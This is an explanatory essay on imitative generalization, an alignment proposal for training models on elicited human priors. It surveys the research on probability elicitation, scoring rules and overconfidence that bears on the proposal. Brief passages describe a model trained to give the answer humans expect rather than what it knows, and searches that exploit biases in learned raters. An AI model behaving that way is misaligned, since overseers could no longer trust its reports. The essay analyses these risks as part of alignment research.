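# Can human priors be elicited at the scale imitation-based alignment schemes need?

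## The proposal to train models on human priors

Imitative generalization is a proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed it in 2020 as "learning the prior". It aims to produce a model that draws the same conclusions from a large body of data as a person would after reading and absorbing all of it. Nobody can read billions of examples, so people judge how plausible various background assumptions are and what those assumptions imply for one case at a time, while machines search through the assumptions and add up the judgments. The proposal therefore needs a large number of human plausibility judgments of a rather unusual kind. Christiano suggested treating the person, for a start, as an oracle for a reasonable prior, so that work on the machine-learning difficulties could begin. Psychologists and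 statisticians have studied for decades how far real people fall short of that assumption.

### A generalization nobody chose

Suppose developers have a dataset D of cases x with known answers y, and want answers for a different dataset D*. D might hold forecasting questions from the past few years, and D* questions about the years to come. The usual method is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D*. But many functions fit D about equally well and give different answers on D*. The one the network learns depends on its architecture, the optimizer and other technical details. Researchers call this tendency to learn some functions rather than others the network's inductive bias.

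As in statistics, a prior here is how probable someone considers a claim before seeing the data in question. A person who has never seen a husky still thinks the word is far more likely to name a kind of animal than a kind of weather. A network starts with no such belief, and nobody chose the bias it has instead. This leads to familiar errors. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) notes that vision models latch on to background textures and language models to word patterns. It also reports a spurious link between sentence structure and subject area in language models that had already gone through many rounds of training and alignment.

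Where people can check the answers on D*, they can find such errors and train them away. The proposal is for cases where they can't. Beth Barnes worked on the scheme with Christiano and wrote a simplified exposition of it, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). In it, Barnes points out that developers can train a model only on questions people can answer. On harder questions, the model may then report what it has learned, or it may give the answer a human would have given, even when its own information supports a different one. Both behaviours fit the training data. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, also in 2021, Barnes gave a reason to fear the second behaviour. Training data contain mistakes, and each one slightly favours a system that reasons about the training process over one that honestly models the world, because the first system will reproduce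 the mistake and score better.

The scheme also addresses a weakness in debate, a training method in which two models argue over a question and a human judges who won. Debate works well for claims that break down into checkable steps, but badly for claims whose only support is that a rule worked on the training data. One such claim might be that arguments from conservation of energy solve a certain type of physics problem more often than arguments from forces. Whenever the opponent denies a claim like this, someone has to go back through the data to check it. Imitative generalization would go through the data once and produce an object that people can consult. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts it has learned about the world. If they are right, knowledge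 of this kind may be a large part of what human overseers lack.

### From forecasts to a search over assumptions

If D and D* are both small, the proposal needs no machine learning, because a forecaster can study D and answer the questions in D*. If D* is large, the forecaster answers a random sample of it, and a network trained on those answers predicts the rest. The forecaster still does the generalizing from past to future, so the network only has to generalize from a random sample to the rest of the same pool, where neural networks are most dependable.

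The trouble starts when D is too large to study. Christiano's answer is to bring in a background model, Z: a body of assumptions, rules and estimates that in the simplest version fills a few pages. For forecasting, Z might contain some methods of extrapolating trends, a few assumptions about how the world works, and guesses at important quantities. Someone who never sees D as a whole can still read Z and judge how plausible it is on its face. Call that judgment Prior(Z). The same person can also take Z on trust and judge how probable an answer y is for a single case x, which is P(y | x, Z). The best background model, Z*, is the one that maximizes

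log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every pair (x, y) in D.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to Prior(Z) times the probability of D given Z. The probability of D given Z is a product over single cases if, once Z is fixed, knowing the answer to one case doesn't help a person predict the answer to another. This independence assumption lets people look at one case at a time while a computer does the sum, but it also means that Z must contain any lesson connecting the cases.

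Z can also be a full state of belief, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind than one definite story. Such a state might, for example, treat every value between 2 and 3 as equally likely for an epidemic's reproduction number. Prior(Z) then stands for how far that state of belief departs from what people believed beforehand (technically a KL divergence, which counts against Z). Barnes notes in an appendix that on this reading the search gives the same result as a correct Bayesian update on all of D, though in her worked example she looks for a single best text.

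### The husky example

In the example, the labellers have to recognize dog breeds. They know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and no field guide exists. They have a labelled set of photographs, D, in which every husky stands on snow. A network fitted to D may well learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. That rule works as well as any other on D but fails on the unlabelled set, D*, where some huskies stand on grass.

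Here, Z is a set of written instructions for labellers. One candidate defines a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and another defines it as whatever appears in a picture with a lot of snow. Labellers would do equally well on D with either, so the sum over D can't separate them and the choice depends on the prior. Even people who have never heard of huskies find it bizarre for a breed's name to depend on whether there is snow on the ground, so their prior favors the first definition.

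Suppose D contains 200 photographs of huskies, and labellers using either guidebook give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on each. Both guidebooks score 200 × ln 0.9, or about −21 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural-log probability; a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7.) If people find the wolf description 10,000 times as plausible as the snow description, the prior puts the wolf guidebook ahead by ln 10,000, or about 9 nats. Because the data are tied, a much smaller gap would also have decided the result. It is harder to say how exact the prior must be when the data favour one guidebook.

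No workforce could rate every possible guidebook, let alone every photograph under every guidebook, so Barnes has networks learn to predict the ratings. The training runs as follows:

1. People rate how plausible various guidebooks are. They also rate, for photographs in D, how plausible a label is if a given guidebook is correct. One imitation model, a network that predicts what people would answer, learns each kind of rating.
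2. A search looks for the guidebook Z* with the highest total score, using the imitation models in place of people.
3. While the search runs, people keep rating guidebooks like those it has reached, and the imitation models retrain on the new ratings. Otherwise the imitation models would themselves be extrapolating in the way the scheme exists to avoid.
4. People receive Z* and use it to label photographs from D*. A final network learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

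In step 4, a labeller might look at a photograph of a husky on grass, read the description of a wolf-like dog, and estimate how likely it is that the photograph shows a husky. The final network never has to generalize from snow to grass on its own.

The random sample helps ensure that the average answer is good, but it does little to rule out rare disasters. Suppose people check N answers and the finished model then gives 10N more. A model that gives a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N) would pass all the checks about 90% of the time, and would then have roughly a 63% chance of producing at least one disaster. Christiano granted that failures too rare to show up in training need some other remedy. He claimed only that the scheme gets the usual behaviour right, which any other remedy depends on.

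Barnes also acknowledges that the dog example is artificial. If labellers could learn the breeds by browsing D, the scheme would be unnecessary. It is useful only when the link between appearance and breed is too complicated for people to infer from a few examples. Teaching someone a breed is also probably much easier with pictures than with a description, so written guidebooks might work less well than wordless pattern recognition. She suggests adding diagrams.

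### What people would have to judge

The scheme collects three sorts of judgment.

| What the person sees | What the person judges | What the judgment trains |
|---|---|---|
| A background model Z, without the data | How plausible Z is | The imitation model of Prior(Z) |
| A case from D with its answer, and a Z to take as true | How plausible that answer is | The imitation model of P(y given x and Z) |
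| A case from D*, and Z* to take as true | How plausible each possible answer is | The final model |

People might also write or edit background models themselves, so that a network can learn to explore as they do and guide the search. This work would be demonstration more than judgment, and the scheme could in principle do without it.

Only the rating of Z itself is a prior. The ratings of cases are conditional, so labellers have to set aside any doubts about the guidebook and work out what would follow if it were right.

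Barnes calls a direct request for such probabilities "unreasonable". A text of 1,000 independent claims, each 99% certain, has a probability of about 0.00004 of being entirely true, and nobody has a feel for numbers that small. Her labellers instead compare two guidebooks, or two cases, and pick the more plausible. This method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots on people's preferences. A network learns a score for each item such that the differences between scores predict people's choices. The search needs only differences in log prior, so adding a constant to every score does no harm. But multiplying them all by a number greater than one would give the prior too much weight relative to the data, and a single choice between two texts doesn't show how much more plausible the chosen one is.

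In statistics, elicitation means getting people to state their beliefs by asking them a planned set of questions. For example, an engineer who needs a failure rate for a new valve might ask five maintenance chiefs how many valves in a thousand they expect to fail within a year. Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so it should rain on about 80% of the days to which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. They are coherent if they are consistent with each other. Someone who gives a 70% probability that a dog is a husky and a 60% probability that it is an Arctic breed has broken the rules of probability, since every husky is an Arctic breed, and we can tell this without knowing the dog's breed.

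A scheme with many raters can average out most careless answers, but not systematic errors. If most labellers find a longer text more plausible simply because it is longer, the average of a thousand labellers will have the same bias. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, describes a similar bias in chatbot training, where reward models (the networks that predict human ratings) score longer answers higher than their quality warrants. Human raters may share this bias, especially when they are tired or can't evaluate the content. An imitation model of the prior would learn such a bias too, and a search for the highest score would exploit it.

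Lechner and colleagues prove that a few bad judgments can cause many mistakes in debate. They construct learning problems in which some learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is faultless, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k if the judge is wrong in k rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, the long-run error rate can fall to the rate of wrong labels. The result doesn't carry over directly to imitative generalization, which has some protection that debate lacks because the known answers in D count against a bad Z. However, the prior matters most where those answers don't settle the question, and there nothing in D corrects a bias in people's judgments.

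### How far the proposal has got

Barnes described imitative generalization as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and she told Filan in an interview that nothing available at the time seemed likely to work. Researchers could describe versions that would do the right thing, but these were hopelessly impractical. The central difficulty was and still is deciding what Z should look like.

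People can read plain text, but a plain-text Z containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be enormously long, and searching over long texts is hard because there is no gradient to follow. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. Barnes doubts that anyone could write instructions on protein folding that a person could use. Her alternative is a Z made of a neural network plus notes on what its parts do. One note might identify a neuron as a detector of dog ears. People would then judge whether the wiring and the notes make sense together. For example, a husky detector that took input from a snow detector, but not from detectors for ears, coat or tail, would look wrong to them.

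Any version of the proposal has to handle a Z that is just an instruction to copy the output of some large network trained on D. This Z does very well on D but leaves the original problem unsolved. The human prior has to penalize it enough for a more informative Z to score higher, and nobody has said how large that penalty must be.

Christiano at first imagined that Z might grow to the size of a library or larger, with AI assistants helping people judge what they could never read. About a year later he had largely moved away from this idea. He reasoned that a network's weights are already a compressed record of what D teaches and that Z has to compete with them, so Z will probably be about as large as the network and look much like its weights. This would change the elicitation problem considerably, because anyone can have an opinion about a description of huskies, but it is far from clear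 that people have any prior over several billion annotated weights, or could form one without a lot of help.

The idea has a modest place in the plans of large AI companies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists it among several attempts to get good generalization from weak signals if human supervision stays flawed. Google DeepMind planned to put most of its effort into debate because it was more hopeful about improving supervision than about understanding and controlling how models generalize. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using debate or any similar protocol in production for scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors.

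No one seems to have published a full implementation of imitative generalization, and the closest experiments don't ask people how plausible a hypothesis is. The nearest is a small-scale version in Ellis (2023), *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. The larger of its two tests used data from 1,596 people who had tried to learn 112 invented concepts, such as a rule picking out certain coloured shapes, from a series of examples. One language model proposed candidate rules in English, and a second translated them into code that checked them against the examples. A prior then weighted the candidates. Ellis tuned this prior until the whole system's predictions matched people's answers, and so inferred it from their behaviour instead of asking them for it. Tuning the prior proved critical, and the resulting system accounted for 81% of the variance in human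 responses and came within 3% of human accuracy, well ahead of GPT-4 alone.

This result is encouraging evidence that a prior over sentences can be learned from human data and that it improves generalization. But the setting is very favorable. The rules are short, code applies them, and the participants could learn most of the concepts unaided, so the case that motivates the scheme never arises. Less encouragingly, when Ellis tuned the prior for accuracy instead of resemblance to people, the system slightly surpassed human accuracy but matched human judgments less well.

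An explicit prior may not be the best way to imitate human learning. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model fine-tuned directly on people's responses followed the course of their learning more closely than any existing Bayesian model, including Ellis's, and made similar errors. But such a model doesn't provide a Z that anyone could read and object to.

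Other recent work resembles single parts of the scheme. *TextReg* (2026) searches over the wording of a prompt under a penalty against overfitting, much as the scheme searches over a written Z under a prior. Its developers optimized prompts on puzzles about three objects and tested them on puzzles about five and seven. The penalty is based on the designers' idea of a good prompt, not on human ratings. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models before fine-tuning on synthetic documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on which principles the documents had discussed. Developers can therefore influence how a model generalizes without changing its fine-tuning examples. In that experiment the researchers chose the influence themselves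 and wrote it into the documents, whereas Christiano would have developers find it by asking people what they believe.

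## Which belief is wanted, and how exactly it must be measured

A labeller who rates the plausibility of a guidebook about dogs may hold a sensible belief but report something else, because they are tired, misread the scale or write what they think the developers want. Their answer then lacks fidelity, meaning that it doesn't match what they believe. They may also report exactly what they believe but be mistaken about dogs, in which case the belief lacks accuracy. Better questions can improve fidelity, but they won't make the labeller's beliefs about dogs more accurate.

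### Fidelity and accuracy

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count an expert's judgments as validated only if they have both properties. They also cite an observation by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues that nobody can measure fidelity, because elicitation is the only way to find out what an expert believes. If two ways of asking produce different answers, nobody can check which is closer to the expert's actual belief. The expert may not even have had a settled belief before being asked.

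Accuracy is easier to measure in principle, since analysts can compare judgments with observations, but they rarely do because people turn to experts mainly where observations are missing. Winkler, Hora and Baca argue in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (1992) that there is no "true" probability of, say, a serious accident at a particular nuclear plant next year, only the judgments of people who have looked at the evidence, and that well-informed people may differ. If someone gives an accident a 2% chance and it happens, that doesn't prove them wrong. Only a long run of such judgments can show whether the person is calibrated.

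The claim must also be definite. Winkler and colleagues recommend a clairvoyance test, in which a question is complete if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking for more information. They also advise analysts to ask only about things that somebody could observe, at least in theory. A simple model of water moving through rock may contain a single number for the spacing of fractures, but real fractures come in many lengths and directions, so that number has no true value. Analysts should ask about a measurable quantity, such as permeability, and calculate the model's number from it.

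The husky guidebook fails the clairvoyance test as it stands. A clairvoyant would need to know how fluffy a dog must be to count as fluffy, and whether the guidebook counts as right if it picks out 95% of huskies along with a few malamutes. Labellers who compare two guidebooks will probably settle such questions for themselves, in different ways and without saying so.

All of the scheme's judgments must be faithful, but only some need to be accurate. Ratings of photographs, for instance, should follow from the guidebook even when it is absurd. In the discussion under *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) stressed that developers should not optimize the network imitating these judgments to predict the data well. If developers paid labellers to match the known labels in D, anyone who had noticed that huskies look like wolves would answer "husky" for a wolf-like dog on grass, whichever guidebook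 they were given. Both guidebooks would then get the same score, so developers could no longer use the data to choose between them.

It is less clear which prior is wanted. If developers only want to draw the conclusions a person would draw, they need a faithful record of that person's prior, even if it is foolish. But they also want correct answers on D*. Christiano writes of the "ideal" beliefs of a human who has updated on D, which suggests something closer to what a person would believe after careful thought than to a first reaction. This makes fidelity even harder to check, since nobody may hold that belief yet.

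It is also not obvious whose belief the elicited prior would be. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asks "Whose probability distribution is this?" of any method that combines several experts' beliefs by a formula. Suppose half the labellers give a background model a probability of 1 in 10 and the other half 1 in 1,000. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 20, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 1 in 100. No labeller believes either number, and the choice between them changes the log prior by 1.6 nats.

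### Paying for honest answers

Paying people can encourage them to report their beliefs faithfully. A scoring rule is a formula that sets a person's reward according to the probability they stated and what then happened. It is strictly proper if people can maximize their expected reward only by stating what they believe.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a rule of this kind that many economists now prefer. A computer picks a red or a blue urn, and a participant reports a probability q that it picked the red urn. The participant then wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. The table shows how someone who believes the probability of red is 0.8 would fare.

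| Reported probability of red | Chance of the prize if red | Chance of the prize if blue | Overall chance, for a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Someone who believes p and reports q lowers their chance of winning by (q − p)², so the best report is q = p. But the incentive to report accurately is weak near the truth. Reporting 0.7 when you believe 0.8 lowers the chance by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents.

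The experimenters couldn't see their participants' beliefs, so they supplied one. They told undergraduates the chance that the urn was red, as a number out of ten, and asked them to report it. An earlier version of the paper, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), *Belief Elicitation*, reported an error rate above 40% among participants who had full information about the payoffs. Only 15% of them told the truth consistently. The false reports tended towards 50%. When the experimenters withheld the payoff numbers, false reports became much less common and no longer tended towards 50%. In another version, participants learned the payoffs gradually from feedback after each round, and became less truthful as they learned. The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards 50%, but it used data from the original sessions, so it mostly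 checks the analysis rather than whether other people would behave the same way.

Errors of this kind can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known study in which men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more men chose to enter a competition. The repeat gave the same result without payoff details, but the reported beliefs showed no gap in confidence when those details were included.

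Weak incentives to correct small errors in probability matter more for log priors than for ordinary forecasts. Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance but reports 11% lowers their chance of the prize by only one percentage point, but shifts the log prior by 2.4 nats. A logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, penalizes errors about rare events more heavily, but the expected penalty is still small. Someone who believes 1 in 10,000 and reports 1 in 1,000 expects to lose about 0.0007 nats of score under this rule, while the log prior shifts by 2.3 nats.

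All such rules also need an outcome. We can find out whether an urn is red or blue, but not whether the wolf guidebook was the right one. Bets have the same problem. Winkler and colleagues describe letting a meteorologist choose between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if a red ball is drawn from an urn, and varying the share of red balls until the meteorologist has no preference. That share is the meteorologist's probability of rain. A similar bet on a guidebook can still help people think, but nobody could ever settle it.

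Developers could mix in claims with known answers and score labellers on those. This would be better than paying labellers when the search chooses the guidebooks they rated highly, because their own ratings help decide what the search chooses, so the payments would partly reward them for agreeing with each other. Labellers who can't tell which claims have known answers would have some reason to be honest about all of them. The scores would measure their skill only on claims that someone can check, and the developers would have to assume that it carries over to the rest.

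### Indirect checks

When researchers have no outcomes to check answers against, they look instead for properties that a faithful record of a settled belief should have. The answers should be coherent, and the same person should give about the same answer next month or when the question is reworded. If the belief is supposed to be common to most people, different people should agree.

Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) report a similar list of criteria in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, a review of how statisticians obtain priors from experts. It includes responsiveness (answers change when beliefs change) and feasibility, which covers cost. They think validity, which corresponds to fidelity here, may be the hardest to assess.

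A labeller who always picks the longer of two texts will never pick A over B, B over C and C over A. They will make the same choices next month and agree with every other labeller who has the same habit. Rewording the texts could expose them, but only if it changes which one is longer. A responsiveness check could also expose them, because they would still pick the longer text after learning that it contained an error. Passing these checks is therefore weak evidence of fidelity, though failing them is strong evidence that something is wrong.

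The training method can also hide failures. A network that learns one score for each guidebook can't represent circular preferences, so its scores will look coherent even if the labellers' choices were not. Developers would have to check the raw choices for circular preferences before training. They would also need to ask people to make the same comparisons more than once, which uses up judgments that could have gone to new guidebooks.

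Mikkola and colleagues suggest testing an elicitation method more directly, by training participants on data from a model whose priors the researchers know and then checking whether the method recovers those priors. Danz and colleagues did this in the simplest case, by putting the probability on the screen. This avoids O'Hagan's problem, but only for beliefs that the researchers have supplied. The conviction that a breed's name shouldn't depend on the weather comes from years of experience with animals and words, and a method that recovers a number participants have just learned might still distort a conviction like this.

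### Whether human priors are good enough

Even a perfect record of people's priors would be of limited use if the priors were bad. A reader commenting on Barnes's exposition objected that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason science is necessary. The reader also thought that only the human prior stops Z from filling up with specific claims about the world.

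Barnes agreed that people aren't necessarily good at this. Her main answer was that, in theory, we can't get a better prior than the best one an amplified human can offer. An amplified human is a person with AI systems helping them judge what they couldn't judge alone. If amplified humans decided that a neural network's built-in prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it. As for science, she replied that it mostly gathers data and measures how well theories predict them, but infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists still need a prior to prefer the simple and elegant ones.

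She is right that science needs priors. But when two theories fit the data equally well, scientists can often design an experiment to separate them, whereas the scheme can use only D. If every husky in D is on snow, nobody in the scheme takes a photo of one on grass to test which theory is right.

Letting people adopt a better prior helps only if they can recognize one. Someone who knows little about protein folding may also be unable to say which network has a suitable bias for proteins, and someone who is overconfident will see no reason to defer. People who do defer to a network's prior need some reason to expect it to generalize well from D to D*, and they lacked such a reason at the start.

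Christiano's scheme also depends on amplification working. He acknowledged that it requires slightly more of amplification than other plans do, because the AI assistance has to arrive at the right prior as well as the right answers. He added that it "remains to be seen" whether amplification or debate will work at all.

Barnes's reply works against proposals to replace human judgment with another source of priors, since people would have to judge the replacement too. But the best available prior may still be poor. The reply is also about what amplified humans believe, whereas the scheme will use what they report. Whether those reports are good enough depends on how much error the scheme can tolerate, which can be worked out.

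### How much error the data can correct

The search compares two background models, A and B, by the difference between their scores:

log [Prior(A) / Prior(B)] + Σ log [P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B)]

If A and B predict D equally well, as the two husky guidebooks did, the sum is zero and people only have to get the order of the priors right.

Now suppose people have the order wrong and find the snow guidebook ten times as plausible, which puts it ahead by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Someone then adds one photograph of a husky on grass to D. Labellers using the wolf guidebook give the label "husky" a probability of 0.95, and labellers using the snow guidebook give it 0.05. The photograph shifts the balance by ln (0.95 / 0.05), about 2.9 nats, which puts the wolf guidebook ahead. If people had found the snow guidebook a hundred times as plausible, it would have started 4.6 nats ahead and stayed ahead after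 one such photograph, but not after two. Each such photograph multiplies the error that the data can overturn by 19.

Statisticians reason similarly about when elicitation is worthwhile. Mikkola and colleagues recommend it when people already know a good deal and the data are limited. In other cases, they say, it may be enough to get the order of magnitude right or to rule out nonsensical results.

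This helps a scheme with billions of examples only where those examples bear on the question. A billion photographs of huskies on snow, for example, can't correct even a twofold error about whether snow matters.

When the prior and the data disagree, the size of the prior gap matters as well as its direction, and pairwise comparisons are a poor guide to size. Under the usual method, if 99 labellers out of 100 prefer the wolf guidebook, the network learns a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, whether those labellers find it ten times as plausible or a million times. The gap measures how reliably people choose one text over the other, which need not equal the difference in log prior. Christiano suggested that people might report the ratio of two priors, which would supply the size but require them to put a number on it.

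The sum over D also consists of human judgments, or imitations of them, and the larger D is, the less systematic error the scheme can tolerate in each conditional judgment. Suppose two background models deserve the same score, but one is written more clearly, so labellers using it give the known answers an average probability of 0.901 instead of 0.900. Over 200 cases, this adds about 0.2 nats to the clearer model's score, which hardly matters. Over a million cases, it adds about 1,100 nats, far more than any plausible difference between the two models' log priors.

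### Small errors in long texts

A similar problem arises within Z. Suppose a background model consists of 1,000 independent claims, and people give each claim a probability of 0.99 when they should have given it 0.98. The log prior is then too high by 1,000 × ln(0.99 / 0.98), or about 10 nats, which is a factor of about 26,000 in probability. It would take four photographs like the husky on grass to offset this error.

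Few people can distinguish 98% confidence from 99%. O'Hagan reports an experiment in which people taking his courses imagined being taxi drivers with a passenger to deliver to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, while others first gave a time they were "almost sure" to beat. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. O'Hagan thinks people choose a range that is very likely to be right, and would give the same range if asked for 99%. He cautions that this was a single small sample. If he is right, this is a serious problem for a long Z, because the difference between 95% and 99% on each of 1,000 claims adds up to about 41 nats.

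Random errors do much less harm. Suppose each claim's log probability is off by 0.01 nats, about as much as in the example, but in a random direction. Over 1,000 claims these errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3 nats. Over a million claims, the random total grows to about 10 nats, while the systematic total grows to about 10,000.

Some systematic error cancels too, because the search only compares background models with each other. If people overrate every claim by the same amount, two models with 1,000 claims each gain equally, and the gains of a model with 1,000 claims and one with 900 differ by only about 1 nat. But when the lengths are very different, as when a detailed Z competes with a one-line instruction to copy a network's output, the outcome may depend on how much people lower the probability for each additional claim. The claims in a real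 Z would also depend on each other, so the probability of the whole wouldn't be the product of their individual probabilities.

### How a search finds overrated models

Even if random errors cancel within one background model, the search may bring them back, because a model can score highly either by being good or by being overrated.

Suppose a million candidates are equally good, and each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error. The largest of a million such errors averages about 4.9 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 2 nats, the top-rated candidate will look nearly 10 nats better than it is. If the candidates also differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 2 nats, the top-rated one will usually be good, but about half of its lead will still be error.

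If errors follow a bell curve, searching harder makes things worse only slowly. The largest error averages about 3.2 standard deviations among a thousand candidates and about 6.1 among a billion. But real errors may not follow a bell curve. If one text in a million contained a phrase that added 50 nats to its rating, a search through a thousand texts would almost certainly find no such text, while a search through a hundred million would find about a hundred. A search that uses the scores to guide each step relies even less on chance, and researchers have measured this sort of exploitation in systems trained against learned judges.

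Developers can remove part of the problem by having new people rate the winner. If the original error was random, the new ratings will be about right on average and the winner's false lead will disappear. But if the new raters share the weakness that the search exploited, they will repeat the error, however many there are.

Comparing neighbouring texts also lets small errors add up. A search might make 10,000 small edits to a guidebook, with people judging after each one whether the guidebook has become more or less plausible. If they overrate each edited version by 0.01 nats, perhaps because it sounds a little more confident, the final guidebook will look about 100 nats more plausible than it should. No single comparison would look wrong, so developers would have to compare the final version directly with much earlier ones to notice the error.

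### What scale means here

The number of judgments is the most obvious measure of scale. Scoring a million background models on a billion cases takes 10¹⁵ conditional judgments. A thousand people each making 200 a day would need almost 14 million years. Imitation models would make nearly all of these judgments, but nobody knows how many human judgments it would take to train them.

The size of the object matters just as much. Christiano once considered a Z trillions of words long. Reading a single trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years nonstop. *notes on learning the prior*, an essay on Christiano's proposal, points out that size is a much bigger problem for the prior than for predictions. A person labeling a photograph of a dog needs only the passages about dogs that look like it, but to judge how plausible Z is, they have to take account of all of it, including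 parts they will never see.

People also have to give new ratings as the search changes Z. Christiano noted that the imitation model needs to be accurate only near the current Z, so developers don't have to collect ratings of every sort of text. But if a search needs 500 rounds of new ratings and each round takes a day, the search will take well over a year. Winkler and colleagues recommend giving experts several days to several months to study the issues before they answer. At one week a round, the same search would take nearly ten years.

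These demands compete. An online workforce can compare hundreds of thousands of short texts and do it again the next day. A panel of specialists can examine a long, technical text with some care, but it can't start over every time the search changes a paragraph.

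## Laboratory experiments on confidence and calibration

Psychologists have compared people's stated probabilities with the facts since the 1950s, usually by asking general-knowledge questions. These experiments test accuracy, not fidelity, because the experimenters know the right answers but not what participants believe. But some patterns in the errors are clues to whether people believed the numbers they gave.

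### How to measure calibration

For yes-or-no claims, an experimenter collects many probabilities from one person, groups similar ones, and counts how many claims in each group were true. Here are some made-up results for 120 claims.

| Stated probability | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 100% | 20 | 17 | 85% |

This person is well calibrated at 60% but overconfident at the higher probabilities. Their stated probabilities average 75%, but only 68% of the claims were true.

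Measuring one person's calibration takes many questions. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, report simulations of someone who says 20% when they should say 35%, and 80% when they should say 70%. On a 100-question test, this person could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. Developers screening labellers individually would probably need several hundred test questions for each.

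A well-calibrated person's probabilities can also be uninformative. If the person in the table had said 68% every time, they would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but their answers wouldn't have shown which claims were more likely. A network trained on pairwise comparisons relies mostly on people's ability to tell more likely claims from less likely ones, which calibration doesn't measure.

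Participants in these experiments usually give a low and a high figure for an unknown quantity, such as the length of the Nile. If they are calibrated, their 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy call giving ranges that are too narrow "overprecision", to distinguish it from overrating one's performance or one's rank among other people.

### Ranges that miss the truth

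The best-known experiment on ranges appears in Alpert and Raiffa (2013), *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which had circulated as a draft since 1969. Their participants were Harvard students who knew the basics of decision analysis. One group gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it 46% of the time. Another group's ranges should have missed 0.2% of the time but missed 40% of the time. A third group gave figures they would find "astonishingly" low or high, and the truth fell outside these 38% of the time. The level of confidence the experimenters asked for seems to have had little effect on the ranges, as with O'Hagan's imaginary taxi drivers.

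People give ranges that are too narrow even with good data in front of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by T. A. Brown in which 31 people forecast 14 quantities after seeing past figures for each one. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past figures as their range.

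Later experiments have mostly asked people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value, and Moore and Healy report that these ranges contain it less than half the time. Expertise doesn't necessarily help. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv found in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that experts' ranges were centred closer to the true values than novices' but were also narrower, so they missed about as often.

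Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, looked for the cause of overconfidence in three preregistered experiments with 594, 672 and 960 people. They asked about everyday facts in randomly chosen American cities, such as how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. In the first two experiments, participants used sliders to divide the probability among several bins, such as 20 to 30 minutes. A good answer has to allow for both how much commutes vary and how little the participant knows about them. Someone who can't say whether most commutes take 20 minutes or 40 should give a wider distribution than the real one.

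In the first experiment, participants' distributions were on average slightly narrower than the real ones, so participants had not widened them to allow for their own ignorance. Their confidence was about 10 percentage points too high. The experimenters told about half of the participants the median. These participants were more accurate, but they spread the probability just as widely as those who had to guess it.

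In the third experiment, one group chose the category they thought most common and gave the chance that a random person belonged to it. Another group estimated the share of people in the most common category. The first number should be lower, or equal if people are certain they chose the right category. But the averages were 41% and 42%, and the chosen categories contained only 28% of people. Participants who doubted their choice did give lower probabilities, but confident participants offset this by giving probabilities above the estimated share, which no level of confidence can justify. Soll and colleagues conclude that people know they are ignorant but don't know how to allow for it in a distribution.

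These participants were also better with numbers than most. Of the 2,720 people who tried to join the third experiment, only about 60% passed a short arithmetic test.

### Hard questions and statistical artefacts

People are most overconfident when questions are hard, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In one test that Lichtenstein and colleagues gave to psychology graduate students, the least knowledgeable students got 34% of the hardest questions right but gave their answers an average probability of 68%. On the easiest questions, the same students got 85% right and gave an average probability of 82%, so they were slightly underconfident. People's confidence does fall as questions get harder, but by less than their accuracy does. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

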